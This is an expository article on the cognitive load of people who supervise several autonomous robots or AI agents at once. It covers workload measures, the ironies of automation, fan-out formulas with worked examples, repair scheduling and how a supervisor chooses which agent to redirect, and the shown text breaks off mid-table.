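# Cognitive load on people who direct several autonomous agents with high-level commands

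## What a person does when directing several autonomous agents

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines, watches their progress and steps in when something goes wrong, while the machines do the work. The idea dates from the 1960s. Engineers have since used it for planetary rovers, process plants and teams of search robots, and people who hand tasks to several AI programs at once now work in much the same way. The person in charge is the supervisor (robotics papers usually write "operator"). Each machine or program is an agent, meaning something that pursues a given goal for some time without further instruction. Workload, or cognitive load, is the share of the supervisor's limited mental capacity that the job takes up.

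A supervisor in a hut outside a collapsed mine might direct six robots searching the tunnels for survivors. Four are making progress. Robot 2 has stopped at a gap beside a fallen beam because its route planner rejects the gap as too narrow, although the robot would fit. Robot 5 has a motor fault and has not moved for three minutes. The screen shows the robots' positions on a map and a growing list of photographs in which detection software has marked a possible helmet. The supervisor is halfway through that list. None of the robots needs steering, but the supervisor still has to deal with the two that have stopped and check the remaining photographs.

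### From steering to supervising

Teleoperation means steering a machine from a distance. It began with nuclear research in the 1940s and 1950s, when Raymond Goertz built mechanical arms that let people handle radioactive material from behind a shielded wall. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) arranges the ways of controlling a remote robot along a spectrum. It runs from direct control, where the person makes every movement, to supervisory control, where the person gives high-level commands and gets high-level feedback, and the robot needs considerable autonomy to carry the commands out. Shared control falls in between, for instance when a surgeon guides an instrument while the robot compensates for the motion of a beating heart.

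Supervisory control began as a way to deal with delay. A person who steers a robot through a slow radio link has to make a small move, wait to see what happened, and move again. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed giving the robot a goal and letting it handle the fast cycle of sensing and moving on its own. Operators still command the Mars rovers this way, because a signal takes minutes to arrive.

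Sheridan modeled the supervision of robots on a boss directing a human subordinate. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the supervisor passes down goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and receives reports of accomplishments and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. Delegation means giving an agent a goal and limits on how it may reach that goal. Sheridan also noted that many robots could be supervised from one command station.

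The supervisor can get robot 2 past the beam in several ways, which differ in how much the supervisor has to specify. They can drive it through with a joystick (teleoperation in the narrow sense), or click on a waypoint beyond the gap and let the robot drive there. They can give it a goal, such as searching the side tunnel, and let it choose the route. Or they can mark the side tunnel as a priority for the whole team and let the robots' software work out which of the six should go. Real systems offer a mixture of these, and a supervisor may use all of them within a few minutes.

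DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition that ended in 2021. Teams sent robots underground to find objects such as ropes, phones and mannequins, and only one person per team could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. The rule was meant to limit human intervention and push teams towards autonomy, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). The team around the Australian research agency CSIRO moved to higher-level commands as the competition went on. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes early events in which the operator mostly set waypoints, a later one in which robots explored for long stretches from a starting location, and then a system for directing the robots as a team.

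More autonomy did not relieve the single supervisor. Team CoSTAR, another entrant, reported in *NeBula* (2021) that one person supervising a large mixed team became a bottleneck because the cognitive workload was excessive, even near the entrance, where a communication link was available.

### The four parts of one intervention

What fills the supervisor's time, if not steering? In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divided the time a person spends on one robot into at least four parts. With the mine as the example, they look like this:

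1. Monitoring and selection. The supervisor looks up from the photographs, reviews all six robots, sees that two dots have not moved, and decides to deal with robot 2 first.
2. Context switching. Where is robot 2, what was it supposed to be doing there, and what has it already tried? The supervisor has to recover all this before anything else can happen.
3. Problem solving. The camera shows the beam and the gap. The supervisor judges that the robot will fit, and that the tunnel behind is worth the risk.
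4. Command expression. The supervisor clicks on a point beyond the gap.

An ordinary desktop program mostly involves the last two. The first two arise because several agents keep working while nobody is watching them. In Olsen and Wood's experience, command expression is "a minor part" of the total once there are several robots.

High-level commands reduce the effort of giving instructions, which is a minor part of the work. Telling robot 2 to search the side tunnel is quicker than driving it there, and a robot that can plan its own detour also saves the supervisor some problem solving. Neither helps the supervisor notice that robot 2 has stopped or remember why it went that way. Olsen and Wood expected both tasks to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because there are more states to review and more varied situations to pick up again. High-level commands may also make remembering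 harder, because a robot that has run for ten minutes on one instruction is far from where the supervisor last saw it and in a different situation.

The evidence for this breakdown is suggestive but indirect, because most of the time in question is spent thinking. Olsen and Wood had people race to find targets in a simulated maze by dragging goal markers for up to 18 robots. With the simplest robots, which stopped at the first obstacle, and a small screen that needed scrolling, players kept barely more than one robot active on average. They spent their effort entering commands and did very little planning. With robots that could get round obstacles, players spent a larger share of their effort on planning.

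In another test, Olsen and Wood ran one type of robot at five speeds. Faster robots reach trouble sooner, so the players kept fewer of them active, an average of 1.62 at the highest speed and 4.44 at the lowest. The effort per robot, a unitless figure computed from how long robots kept going and how many were active, fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attributed the drop to less monitoring and switching. That seems plausible, but the simplest robots showed the opposite trend at their fastest, when players could not keep even one going continuously. The four parts describe the job well, but nobody in these experiments timed each one.

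Field missions with real robots show the same pattern. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a recreation of the DARPA contest at a test site in Brisbane, with twelve half-hour missions, three or four ground robots at a time, and 16 hidden objects per course. The two operators were experts with about 100 earlier runs each. They could intervene however they liked in half the missions, and could only confirm what the robots had detected in the other half. When free to intervene, they gave the robots high-level direction for 70% of the mission time and teleoperated for about two minutes per mission.

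The teams found 90 of 96 objects with intervention and 81 without it. Most of that gap came from one pair of missions on a course with a narrow passage. On their own, the robots made little progress past the passage and found 7 objects, but they found 14 on the same course when an operator directed them. The operator who watched the unassisted mission thought that a brief turn at the joystick, or "a couple of waypoints", would probably have got the robots moving again. Finding several more objects would therefore have taken only a simple command from someone who noticed the problem and was allowed to act.

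Even experts were weakest at noticing problems. One operator explained that, as with robot 5 in the mine, the only way to know about a motor fault was to "wait until I get to that robot and see that it hasn't moved", and asked for something more like an alert system. Another realised only towards the end of a run that no robot had searched the course's third branch. Checking the robots one by one would not have revealed the gap, because they all had something to do.

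### Workload and situation awareness

Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, defines workload as the cost to the human operator of accomplishing what the mission requires. She observes that the concept would have little practical importance if people could do everything expected of them quickly and reliably. The definition concerns the effect on the person, so two supervisors with the same six robots can have different workloads.

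Researchers usually measure cognitive load by asking people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in during a task or straight after it. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration, and performance (how well people think they did). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, draws on ratings from 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation.

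People mean different things by "workload", so each person first goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six dimensions and picks the one in each pair that matters more to their own idea of it. The number of times they pick a dimension is its weight, from 0 to 5. The overall score is then

workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15,

where r is the rating on a scale and w its weight. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions, and the simpler one came out more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest ("you can take your pick"). A more serious limitation for anyone designing a control room is that the scale has no agreed red line, a score above which the load is too high. Ratings also shift with whatever the person did just before. The scale is good for comparing two arrangements,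 and much less so for declaring one of them safe.

The supervisor's condition also includes situation awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* takes its definition from a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they are likely to do next. In the mine, the supervisor may see that robot 5 has not moved (perception) without realising that its motor has failed (comprehension), or may know both but fail to foresee that the eastern tunnel will now go unsearched (projection).

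Hart's survey of 550 studies found no consistent relationship between workload and situation awareness. Different studies found positive, negative or no correlation, so lowering workload does not always raise awareness. A supervisor can stay aware by working hard to check every robot constantly, or can have a light workload because they have stopped looking.

Too much work harms performance because tasks have to wait. In the Brisbane missions, both operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could direct the robots. They also reviewed photographs later, on average 1 minute 43 seconds after a robot's detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not direct the robots. Submitting a reviewed object took 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds. Directing the robots seems to have taken time away from reviewing. These results call for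 some caution because there were only two operators, nobody had asked them to be fast, and the mission in which they could direct the robots came first on each course, so they already knew the course in the second mission.

Too little work is also a problem, because people's attention drifts when nothing happens and they lose track of what the machines are doing. One of the Brisbane operators, who only had to confirm objects during an autonomous run, reported some of them very late after "being distracted by robots doing cool things". Hart points out that watching for rare events can also carry a very high workload, which researchers attribute to boredom. A designer who removes all the activity may therefore leave the supervisor tired and unaware of what the machines are doing.

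### What automation leaves for the person

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this happens. It is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not think how to automate. These are usually the hard ones: noticing that the automation has gone wrong, working out why, and taking over.

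Monitoring an automated process leaves an operator poorly prepared to take it over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and set the process swinging back and forth. Operators also recall their knowledge of the plant more slowly when they use it less often. Good decisions depend on an up-to-date picture of the process, and someone who has to take over in seconds has no time to build one. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

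Bainbridge argues that operators cannot simply watch more carefully, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If the computer is there because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator also cannot verify each decision in real time, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

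People who monitor automation lose some skill and, more immediately, situation awareness, so they perform worse when they have to take over from it than people who were in control all along. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

The Brisbane operators show how good automation can lead there. After watching the robots work alone, they trusted them more and planned to intervene less. They had reason to, because on an earlier cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the autonomy had taken manual control, rolled robots over and damaged them. One operator suggested that newcomers should start by watching what the robots can do by themselves. That is a sensible introduction, but Bainbridge would not accept it as training, because she argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied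 on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The two Brisbane experts had each done 100 runs, and a newcomer who learns mainly to leave the robots alone won't acquire the same experience. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automation, where people rarely need to step in, may call for the greatest investment in training them.

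Her argument needs some adjustment for a supervisor with several agents. An operator of one reliable plant may wait weeks for a failure. If each of the six robots needs help once every half hour, the supervisor faces a new problem every five minutes on average and gets regular practice at dealing with stuck robots. The running picture does not improve, because the supervisor needs one for each robot, and five of the six go out of date while the supervisor attends to the sixth robot.

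One response is to automate less than the technology allows. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) treats intermediate levels of automation, which keep the person involved in the task, as a way to preserve situation awareness and reduce out-of-the-loop problems. That involvement may take little attention with one machine, but with six robots it all draws on the same supervisor's attention, which delegation was supposed to free.

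## Estimating how many agents one person can direct

The supervisor at the collapsed mine has six robots. Whether a seventh would help find survivors or just sit idle depends mainly on how long each robot can work alone and how long it takes to get it going again. Researchers use these two times to estimate fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work. Trial results alone give little guidance because they vary so much. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) lists simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 drones, or one to eight ground vehicles, at various levels of autonomy.

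### Two formulas and the difference between them

Olsen and Wood start from activity time, which is how long an agent makes useful progress after a command. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to notice, understand and instruct one agent. While one agent is active, the supervisor can deal with as many agents as there are interaction times in that period, so

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

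The other common formula uses neglect time, which is how long the supervisor can ignore an agent before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, count how many interactions with other agents fit into one agent's neglect time, then add one for the agent that is running unattended:

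fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive the same expression from the share of the supervisor's time that one agent takes. If each agent takes a fifth of it, the supervisor can handle five agents.

If an agent runs unattended for 20 minutes, then stops and needs 5 minutes of attention before it moves again, dividing activity time by interaction time gives 20 / 5 = 4 agents. The neglect-time formula gives (20 + 5) / 5 = 5 agents.

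The discrepancy comes from what the agent does during those 5 minutes of attention. Olsen and Wood relate the two times by

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time,

where overlap is the fraction of the interaction time in which the agent is also working. Dividing by interaction time shows that their fan-out equals neglect time / interaction time + overlap. A car keeps moving while the driver steers it, so the overlap is 1 and the formulas agree (on a fan-out of about one, since nobody can neglect a moving car for long). A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so the overlap is 0 and the formulas differ by exactly one. The agent in the example also stands idle.

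Fan-outs of 4 and 5 describe the same arrangement here, because 4 is the average number of agents working and 5 is the size of the team. Suppose five agents take turns, each working for 20 minutes and then needing the supervisor for 5. At any moment, four are working and the supervisor is dealing with the fifth. Confusing the two counts does little harm when an agent runs for a week, but if it runs for 5 minutes and needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is one by the first count and two by the second.

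Both formulas also assume that the supervisor is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Five of the agents in the example would keep the supervisor busy 100% of the time, four 80% and three 60%. A designer who applies the 70% limit would therefore assign three agents, even if everything else in the formulas were right.

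### What counts as acceptable performance

Neglect time depends on the level of performance the designer will accept. Crandall and colleagues describe an agent's expected performance as a curve that declines while the supervisor is away. When the supervisor returns, performance may keep declining briefly while they work out what is happening, and then it recovers. Crandall and colleagues call the pair of neglect time and interaction time the agent's neglect tolerance. If the designer accepts worse performance, neglect time gets longer and the formula can yield a larger team, but interaction time may also grow because the agent is in a worse state when the supervisor returns.

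A larger fan-out is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down can raise its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach trouble. In Olsen and Wood's speed test, players kept fewer than half as many robots moving at the highest speed as at the lowest, but each robot moved five times as fast. Multiplying speed by the number of moving robots gives 13.3 for the slow team and 24.3 for the fast one, so the fast team covered ground almost twice as fast despite its much smaller fan-out.

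More elaborate commands can also fail to increase the number of robots one person can direct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and reasons through a long task. It could run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions might take so much effort that the supervisor has less time for other robots.

### Races in a simulated maze

To find out whether people behave as the formula predicts, Olsen and Wood first paid students to drive simulated robots individually. Some of them just sat out the time and collected the money. The researchers then put groups of eight people in a room with identical workstations and mazes, and gave cash prizes to the first three in each race. Fan-out went up and became more uniform. (Anyone who plans to test a supervisor's capacity with unmotivated volunteers should probably take note.)

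In each race, a player had 18 robots and had to find ten targets in a maze where each area stayed dark until a robot visited it. The robots came in three types, all with the same controls. The simplest type headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The second bounced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. The third could see every obstacle within a certain radius and planned the shortest way around them.

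The researchers deliberately provided eighteen robots, more than anyone could use. They counted the moving robots at regular intervals and took the average as the fan-out. The more direct method is to add robots until the team's results stop improving, but this requires testing every plausible team size with many people, which soon takes too long to be practical.

The first competition consisted of 64 runs in mazes with 35% obstacles. A second group then raced through mazes with 22% obstacles. A third group used mazes with 35% obstacles again, but their display was 800 × 600 pixels instead of the first group's 1600 × 1200, so they had to scroll. Interaction effort, a stand-in for interaction time, is activity time divided by fan-out.

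| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Effort, 35% obstacles, large display | Effort, 35% obstacles, small display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 4.48 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 3.63 |

The researchers could test the formula only indirectly. If it holds, interaction effort should be the same for all three types of robot, because the controls were the same. In the first competition, it was very nearly the same. The planning robots stayed active 3.3 times as long per command as the simplest ones, and players kept 3.5 times as many of them active.

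This is decent support for the formula, though less than it may seem. In the mazes with 22% obstacles, effort ranged from 2.69 to 3.38 across the three types of robot. That gap of about 25% is as large as the effect of the smaller display on the two better types. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference, but with eight players that is weak evidence that the true values are equal.

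The comparison between mazes is more useful to a designer. Removing obstacles raised the fan-out of the simplest robots by about a quarter and that of the planning robots by more than three quarters. Fan-out measured in an easy environment may therefore be badly wrong for a hard one, and the error can be largest for the most capable agents.

The smaller display raised interaction effort by 25 to 46%, depending on the robot, and cut the fan-out of the planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97, even though the robots were as capable as before. By comparing activity time and interaction effort separately, a designer can see whether the agents or the display need work, which fan-out alone does not show.

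### Time that agents spend waiting

So far the calculation assumes that the supervisor turns to an agent as soon as it needs help. In the mine, robot 5 has been standing still for three minutes. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the neglect-time formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

An agent may wait in a queue while the supervisor, who knows about its problem, is busy with another agent. It may also wait because the supervisor has lost situation awareness and does not know that there is a problem. Once the supervisor turns to the agent, it waits again while they decide what to do, but the formula already includes this wait in interaction time. Part of this last wait is context switching, which Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it separately because mouse movements showed when someone turned to a drone,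 but not when they understood its situation.

If the agent in the example waits an average of 5 minutes for attention, the estimate falls from 5 to 3 (20 / (5 + 5) + 1). With an average wait of 1 minute, it is about 4.3.

To measure how long agents wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. They compared four versions of a scheduling aid: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations for avoiding busy periods, and a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

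Waiting averaged 35.0 seconds in the queue, 81.5 seconds while the person dealt with the drone, and 263.7 seconds when nobody had noticed the problem. This last kind made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When the researchers included waiting in the formula for the busier session, predicted capacity fell by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others.

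The recommendations backfired. People who had them fixated on smoothing out the busy periods the software predicted and lost track of what the drones needed at the time. In the busier session, their drones waited unnoticed significantly longer than those of people with the veto system.

With only three people per version, these percentages are rough. To measure unnoticed problems, the researchers counted the time when a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing, which could include some time spent thinking. Still, the gap between 264 seconds and 35 seconds is large, and it agrees with the Brisbane operators' reports of robots that had stopped without their knowledge.

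The formula seems to overstate the effect of queues because it adds all waiting time to interaction time. That is reasonable when the supervisor has missed a problem and is doing nothing useful. But when an agent waits in a queue, the supervisor is busy with another agent, and the formula has already counted those minutes as the other agent's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a conservative upper limit and do not expect it to predict the exact number of vehicles.

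### Why a pilot with two agents can mislead

A designer would like to measure these times with a small team of agents and calculate how large the team can become. Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested this approach in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze, and performance peaked at four to six robots. Crandall and Cummings then tried to calculate that range from the measurements at each team size.

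None of the four methods was consistently accurate. Counting active robots gave an estimate that rose with team size, because the count cannot exceed the number of robots in the team, and reached about four with eight robots. The neglect-time formula's estimate also rose almost in step with team size, and was between four and six only when the measurements came from six or eight robots. Adding waiting time made the estimates much steadier, but they were too low. A fourth method, from Crandall and colleagues, also accounts for how well each robot performs. It gave three for most team sizes and five for one.

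The main reason was that neglect time was much longer in larger teams. People with two robots had time to spare, so they changed a robot's goal or route whenever it seemed to behave oddly, and each change ended a period of neglect. People with eight robots left them alone and sent them deeper into the maze, which took longer. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the supervisor is, and a pilot study with two agents will tend to make them look less independent than they would be in a larger team.

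Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to grow with the number of agents. If it does, the formula's estimate depends on an input that itself changes with the number of agents. In the running example, if a team of four stretched each interaction from 5 minutes to 7, the estimate would fall from 5 to about 3.9. Crandall and Cummings instead found that interactions were slightly shorter, by 2.34 seconds, with eight robots than with two. This does not quite refute the expectation, because they counted the time people spent choosing a robot separately, and their screen showed a warning next to any robot that needed input, which must have saved some searching.

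### The supervisor's own estimate

Olsen and Wood first planned to measure neglect time from the robots alone. They put a robot at a random spot in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed how long it kept going. The results were consistently too high. Videos of the players showed that this was because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it a nearer goal when they did not trust it with a distant one. The researchers therefore switched to activity time, which ends when the robot stops or the person gives it a new command.

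A more recent model, from *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), splits neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, the potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. In that study, the two most common older models both overestimated what people achieved. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) found that the new model was also more accurate in a different test environment.

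Suppose the agent in the example can run for 20 minutes, but the supervisor expects it to fail after 10 and always comes back by then. Even the older formula, with 10 in place of 20, gives a fan-out of 3, although the agent's ability would allow 5. A supervisor who instead expects the agent to run for 40 minutes will leave it idle for the second 20.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concludes from three experiments that the number of agents a person can direct depends on how well the robots' capability suits the way the person allocates attention, not on autonomy alone. If that is right, an upgrade that doubles how long an agent can run may barely raise that number until the supervisor learns to rely on it. Perkins also notes that the older formulas assume one command per agent. They do not fit arrangements where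 the supervisor commands whole groups, so they are of little use for exercises with over 100 robots.

### When the work runs out, or the agents differ

Sometimes the task limits how many agents a person can direct. If there are two targets to reach, a third robot has nothing to do, even if the supervisor has attention to spare. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation. They discovered it by accident when they started all the robots in one corner of the maze, where the edge of the explored area was too short for many of them to work along. Players concentrated on the leading robots and never brought up the ones behind, so the researchers spread the robots around the edge of the maze. The number of active robots still fell towards the end of a run, as fewer targets remained. A low count of active agents can therefore mean either that the supervisor is overloaded or that there is too little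 work.

Teams of different agents raise another problem. Crandall and colleagues propose a simple test: each agent's neglect time has to be long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Imagine three agents that each need 5 minutes of attention. Two can run for 20 minutes and the third for only 8. The average neglect time is 16 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 4.2, so a team of three looks comfortable. But the third agent will stop before the supervisor has spent 10 minutes on the other two. (The test assumes that the supervisor takes the agents in turn. Someone who went back to the third agent between the other two would manage, though without a free minute.)

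People find ways around such limits. Crandall and colleagues tested individual robots with 13 people, used the results to predict how fast teams of three robots would find nine goals, and then had 24 other people direct the teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less capable robots, people finished much faster than predicted by posting robots in different regions and waiting for a goal to appear near one of them, ignoring the rest. The formula assumed that each robot had its own independent job, but in this task any robot could collect any goal.

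### Uneven repairs and the order of dealing with them

All these estimates use averages. An average interaction time of 25 seconds could mean that every problem takes 25 seconds, or that some take 5 and others 45. The average also doesn't reflect when problems arrive, and two robots may well need help at the same time.

In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan of Carnegie Mellon University studied how much the order of repairs affects robots' total downtime. If one robot needs 10 minutes of attention and another needs 5, total downtime is 25 minutes (10 + 15) with the long repair first and 20 minutes (5 + 15) with the short one first. Their scheduling algorithm generally puts short repairs first. If the supervisor has already started on one robot when another requests help, the algorithm recommends switching only if the new repair is shorter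 by more than twice the delay between the two requests.

In one simulation, 25 robots each had a neglect time of 180 units, and repairs took about 5, 25 or 45 units. Dividing 180 by the average repair time of 25 gives 7.2 robots, leaving out the extra one. Within the 180 units, a simulated supervisor dealt with 6.60 robots when taking them in order of arrival and 11.06 when following the algorithm. When repairs varied more widely, at about 5, 85 or 165 units, the supervisor dealt with 1.78 robots in order of arrival and 6.51 with the algorithm.

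The algorithm must have achieved these gains by doing the short repairs and leaving long ones for later, because eleven repairs of average length would take 275 units and only 180 were available. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that long repairs may wait a very long time. Postponing them could be the right choice on a short mission, but on a long one somebody eventually has to do them or give up the robots that need them.

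Mau and Dolan (2007) report in *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* that the maximum team size is always at least as high as fan-out, and that fan-out is a lower bound whenever tasks vary in length or the robots differ. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007) reaches the same conclusion mathematically and in simulations, and adds that variation in neglect time also affects the limit.

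The apparent contradiction between this result and the studies in which fan-out came out too high comes from differences between the supervisors. In the scheduling simulations, the supervisor learns of every request at once, follows the recommended order, and has a good estimate of how long each repair will take. The people in the drone experiment missed problems for minutes at a time. Handling requests in a good order can probably let a supervisor direct more agents than the averages suggest, but only if something else detects the problems.

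### Overload from one minute to the next

Fan-out gives one number for a whole mission, but the demands on the supervisor change constantly. A person may have no trouble with six robots for 20 minutes and then be unable to cope when three of them stop at the same time.

In *Dynamic Operator Overload* (2014), Gartenberg, Trafton and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory modeled a task in which simulated drones suffered damage if they crossed hazard areas. As the task ran, the model predicted when the supervisor would fail to prevent damage, based on how much time they had to act and where their eye fixations showed they were paying attention. The model also worked on variants of the original task.

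The researchers then had the system alert the supervisor whenever the model predicted such a failure, which halved the rate of damage. The comparison group got no alerts, so any reasonable warning might have produced some of the benefit. But unlike fan-out, a live prediction can indicate whether a particular supervisor is about to miss something.

### What to measure

Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, observe that teams in real operation rarely reach the size that people anticipated. Since every formula has blind spots, a designer should log the raw times and not only the resulting number:

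1. The overall result, such as objects found or tasks completed, at several team sizes around the intended one. This shows where adding agents stops helping.
2. Activity time for each command, along with the reason it ended. If agents usually stop by themselves, they need to become more capable. If the supervisor usually interrupts them, the problem may be trust.
3. Interaction time, including the time spent looking without giving a command. The testbed shows details of only one agent at a time, so that each minute of attention clearly belongs to one agent.
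4. Waiting time, with a record of what the supervisor was doing meanwhile. Long queues call for fewer agents or quicker repairs, and unnoticed problems call for a better way of drawing attention to them.
5. The supervisor's estimate of how long each agent will manage alone. The testbed asks for this during the interaction, and the designer can compare it with how long the agent actually could have run.
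6. The share of time for which the supervisor is busy, to compare with the 70% limit.

The longest times matter as well as the averages, since a single 45-minute repair can hold up everything behind it.

A designer can begin the estimate with only one working agent. Crandall and colleagues made people neglect a robot for set periods by giving them arithmetic or a second robot to control, and recorded how the neglected robot's performance fell and recovered. Forty students did 120 ten-minute sessions with simulated robots. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a series of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while one that needed instructions at every junction had almost stopped.

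The researchers repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, with eight people who played Tetris during the periods of neglect. Performance with waypoints still declined less under neglect, but the advantage was less clear than in the simulator. The real robot's estimate of its position was not always accurate, so it sometimes went to the wrong place when a person marked a point on the map. Times from a simulator are good enough for comparing designs, but the number of agents to assign should be based on trials with the real agents.

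## Why the choice of which agent to redirect can become arbitrary

Suppose three of the six robots in the mine stop within the same minute. The supervisor can redirect only one at a time, by giving it a new goal, route or correction, and has to decide which. The choice is arbitrary if it is not based on differences in what is at stake with each robot. For example, the supervisor might choose the robot at the top of the list, the one nearest the cursor or the one whose warning appeared last, although none of these depends on which robot is closest to a survivor.

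A choice can be predictable and still be arbitrary. If someone always starts at the top of the list, the robot at the bottom waits longest for no good reason.

The stakes of the choice depend on how much difference help would make, not on how badly an agent is doing. Robot 5, with its failed motor, is in the worst condition of the six, but nothing the supervisor can do from the hut will move it. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in simulations of a robot fleet, scoring each robot by how much better it would do under a person's control than on its own.

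### Three routes to an arbitrary choice

The choice can be arbitrary when the agents are interchangeable. Suppose two robots have stopped at similar junctions in equally unexplored tunnels, and each needs one click from the supervisor. The supervisor has no reason to prefer either robot and may as well pick one at random.

The agents may differ in ways that the supervisor cannot see. For example, two robots may both appear on the map as stationary dots when one needs a waypoint and the other needs repairs. The supervisor has no basis for choosing between them until they open each robot's camera view. High-level commands probably make this problem more common because they leave the supervisor less familiar with each robot's situation.

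The choice can also become arbitrary when the supervisor can see how the agents differ but has no time to compare them. The screen might show each robot's camera view, battery level and planned route. Comparing this information for three robots could take half a minute, during which all three stand idle and a fourth may stop. Swamy and colleagues designed their system for this problem, because people's limited attention makes it harder for them to work out which robot most needs help as the fleet grows.

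The remedy depends on why the choice is arbitrary. If the agents are interchangeable, a designer can ignore the problem or remove the choice by letting the supervisor give one order to the whole team. If the agents differ in ways the supervisor can't see, the designer needs to improve the display. If the supervisor lacks time to compare the agents, the designer needs to use fewer of them or have the system do some of the comparing. A more detailed display could make the lack of time worse by giving the supervisor more to read.

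### Arbitrary choices that do no harm

A choice is suboptimal if a better one was available. Picking blindly between two interchangeable robots is arbitrary but cannot be suboptimal. A choice can also be suboptimal without being arbitrary. For example, a supervisor who always does the shortest repair first chooses based on a real difference between the agents, but the choice is a bad one if the longest repair is the most urgent.

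In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015), nine trainees and five experienced controllers managed two-minute scenes of simulated air traffic. In one scene, two aircraft approached the same point at right angles and at the same speed. Turning either aircraft would solve the problem equally well, so the choice was arbitrary. Each person saw this scene four times, in mirrored versions mixed in with other scenes so that they would not recognise it.

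Eight of the 14 people turned each aircraft twice, and only three turned the same one every time. If everyone had flipped a coin, about five would have split their choices evenly and about two would never have varied, so the result is not far from chance. Always choosing the aircraft on the left could also produce an even split, because mirroring the scene swaps the two. But eight people were consistent about which aircraft passed behind the other, whichever one they turned. They cared about the resulting traffic pattern, which they could get by instructing either aircraft.

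Arbitrary choices are also harmless when the agents differ too little to be worth comparing, or when the supervisor will soon get to all of them anyway. They do more harm when the supervisor is always behind, because always starting at the top of the list can leave the agent at the bottom without help for the entire mission. Random choices would at least spread the waiting among the agents.

### What it costs to compare the agents

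Agents A, B and C are waiting for help:

| Agent | Help needed | Loss until fixed | Loss rate / help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | 1 unit per minute | 1 |
| B | 2 minutes | 4 units per minute | 2 |
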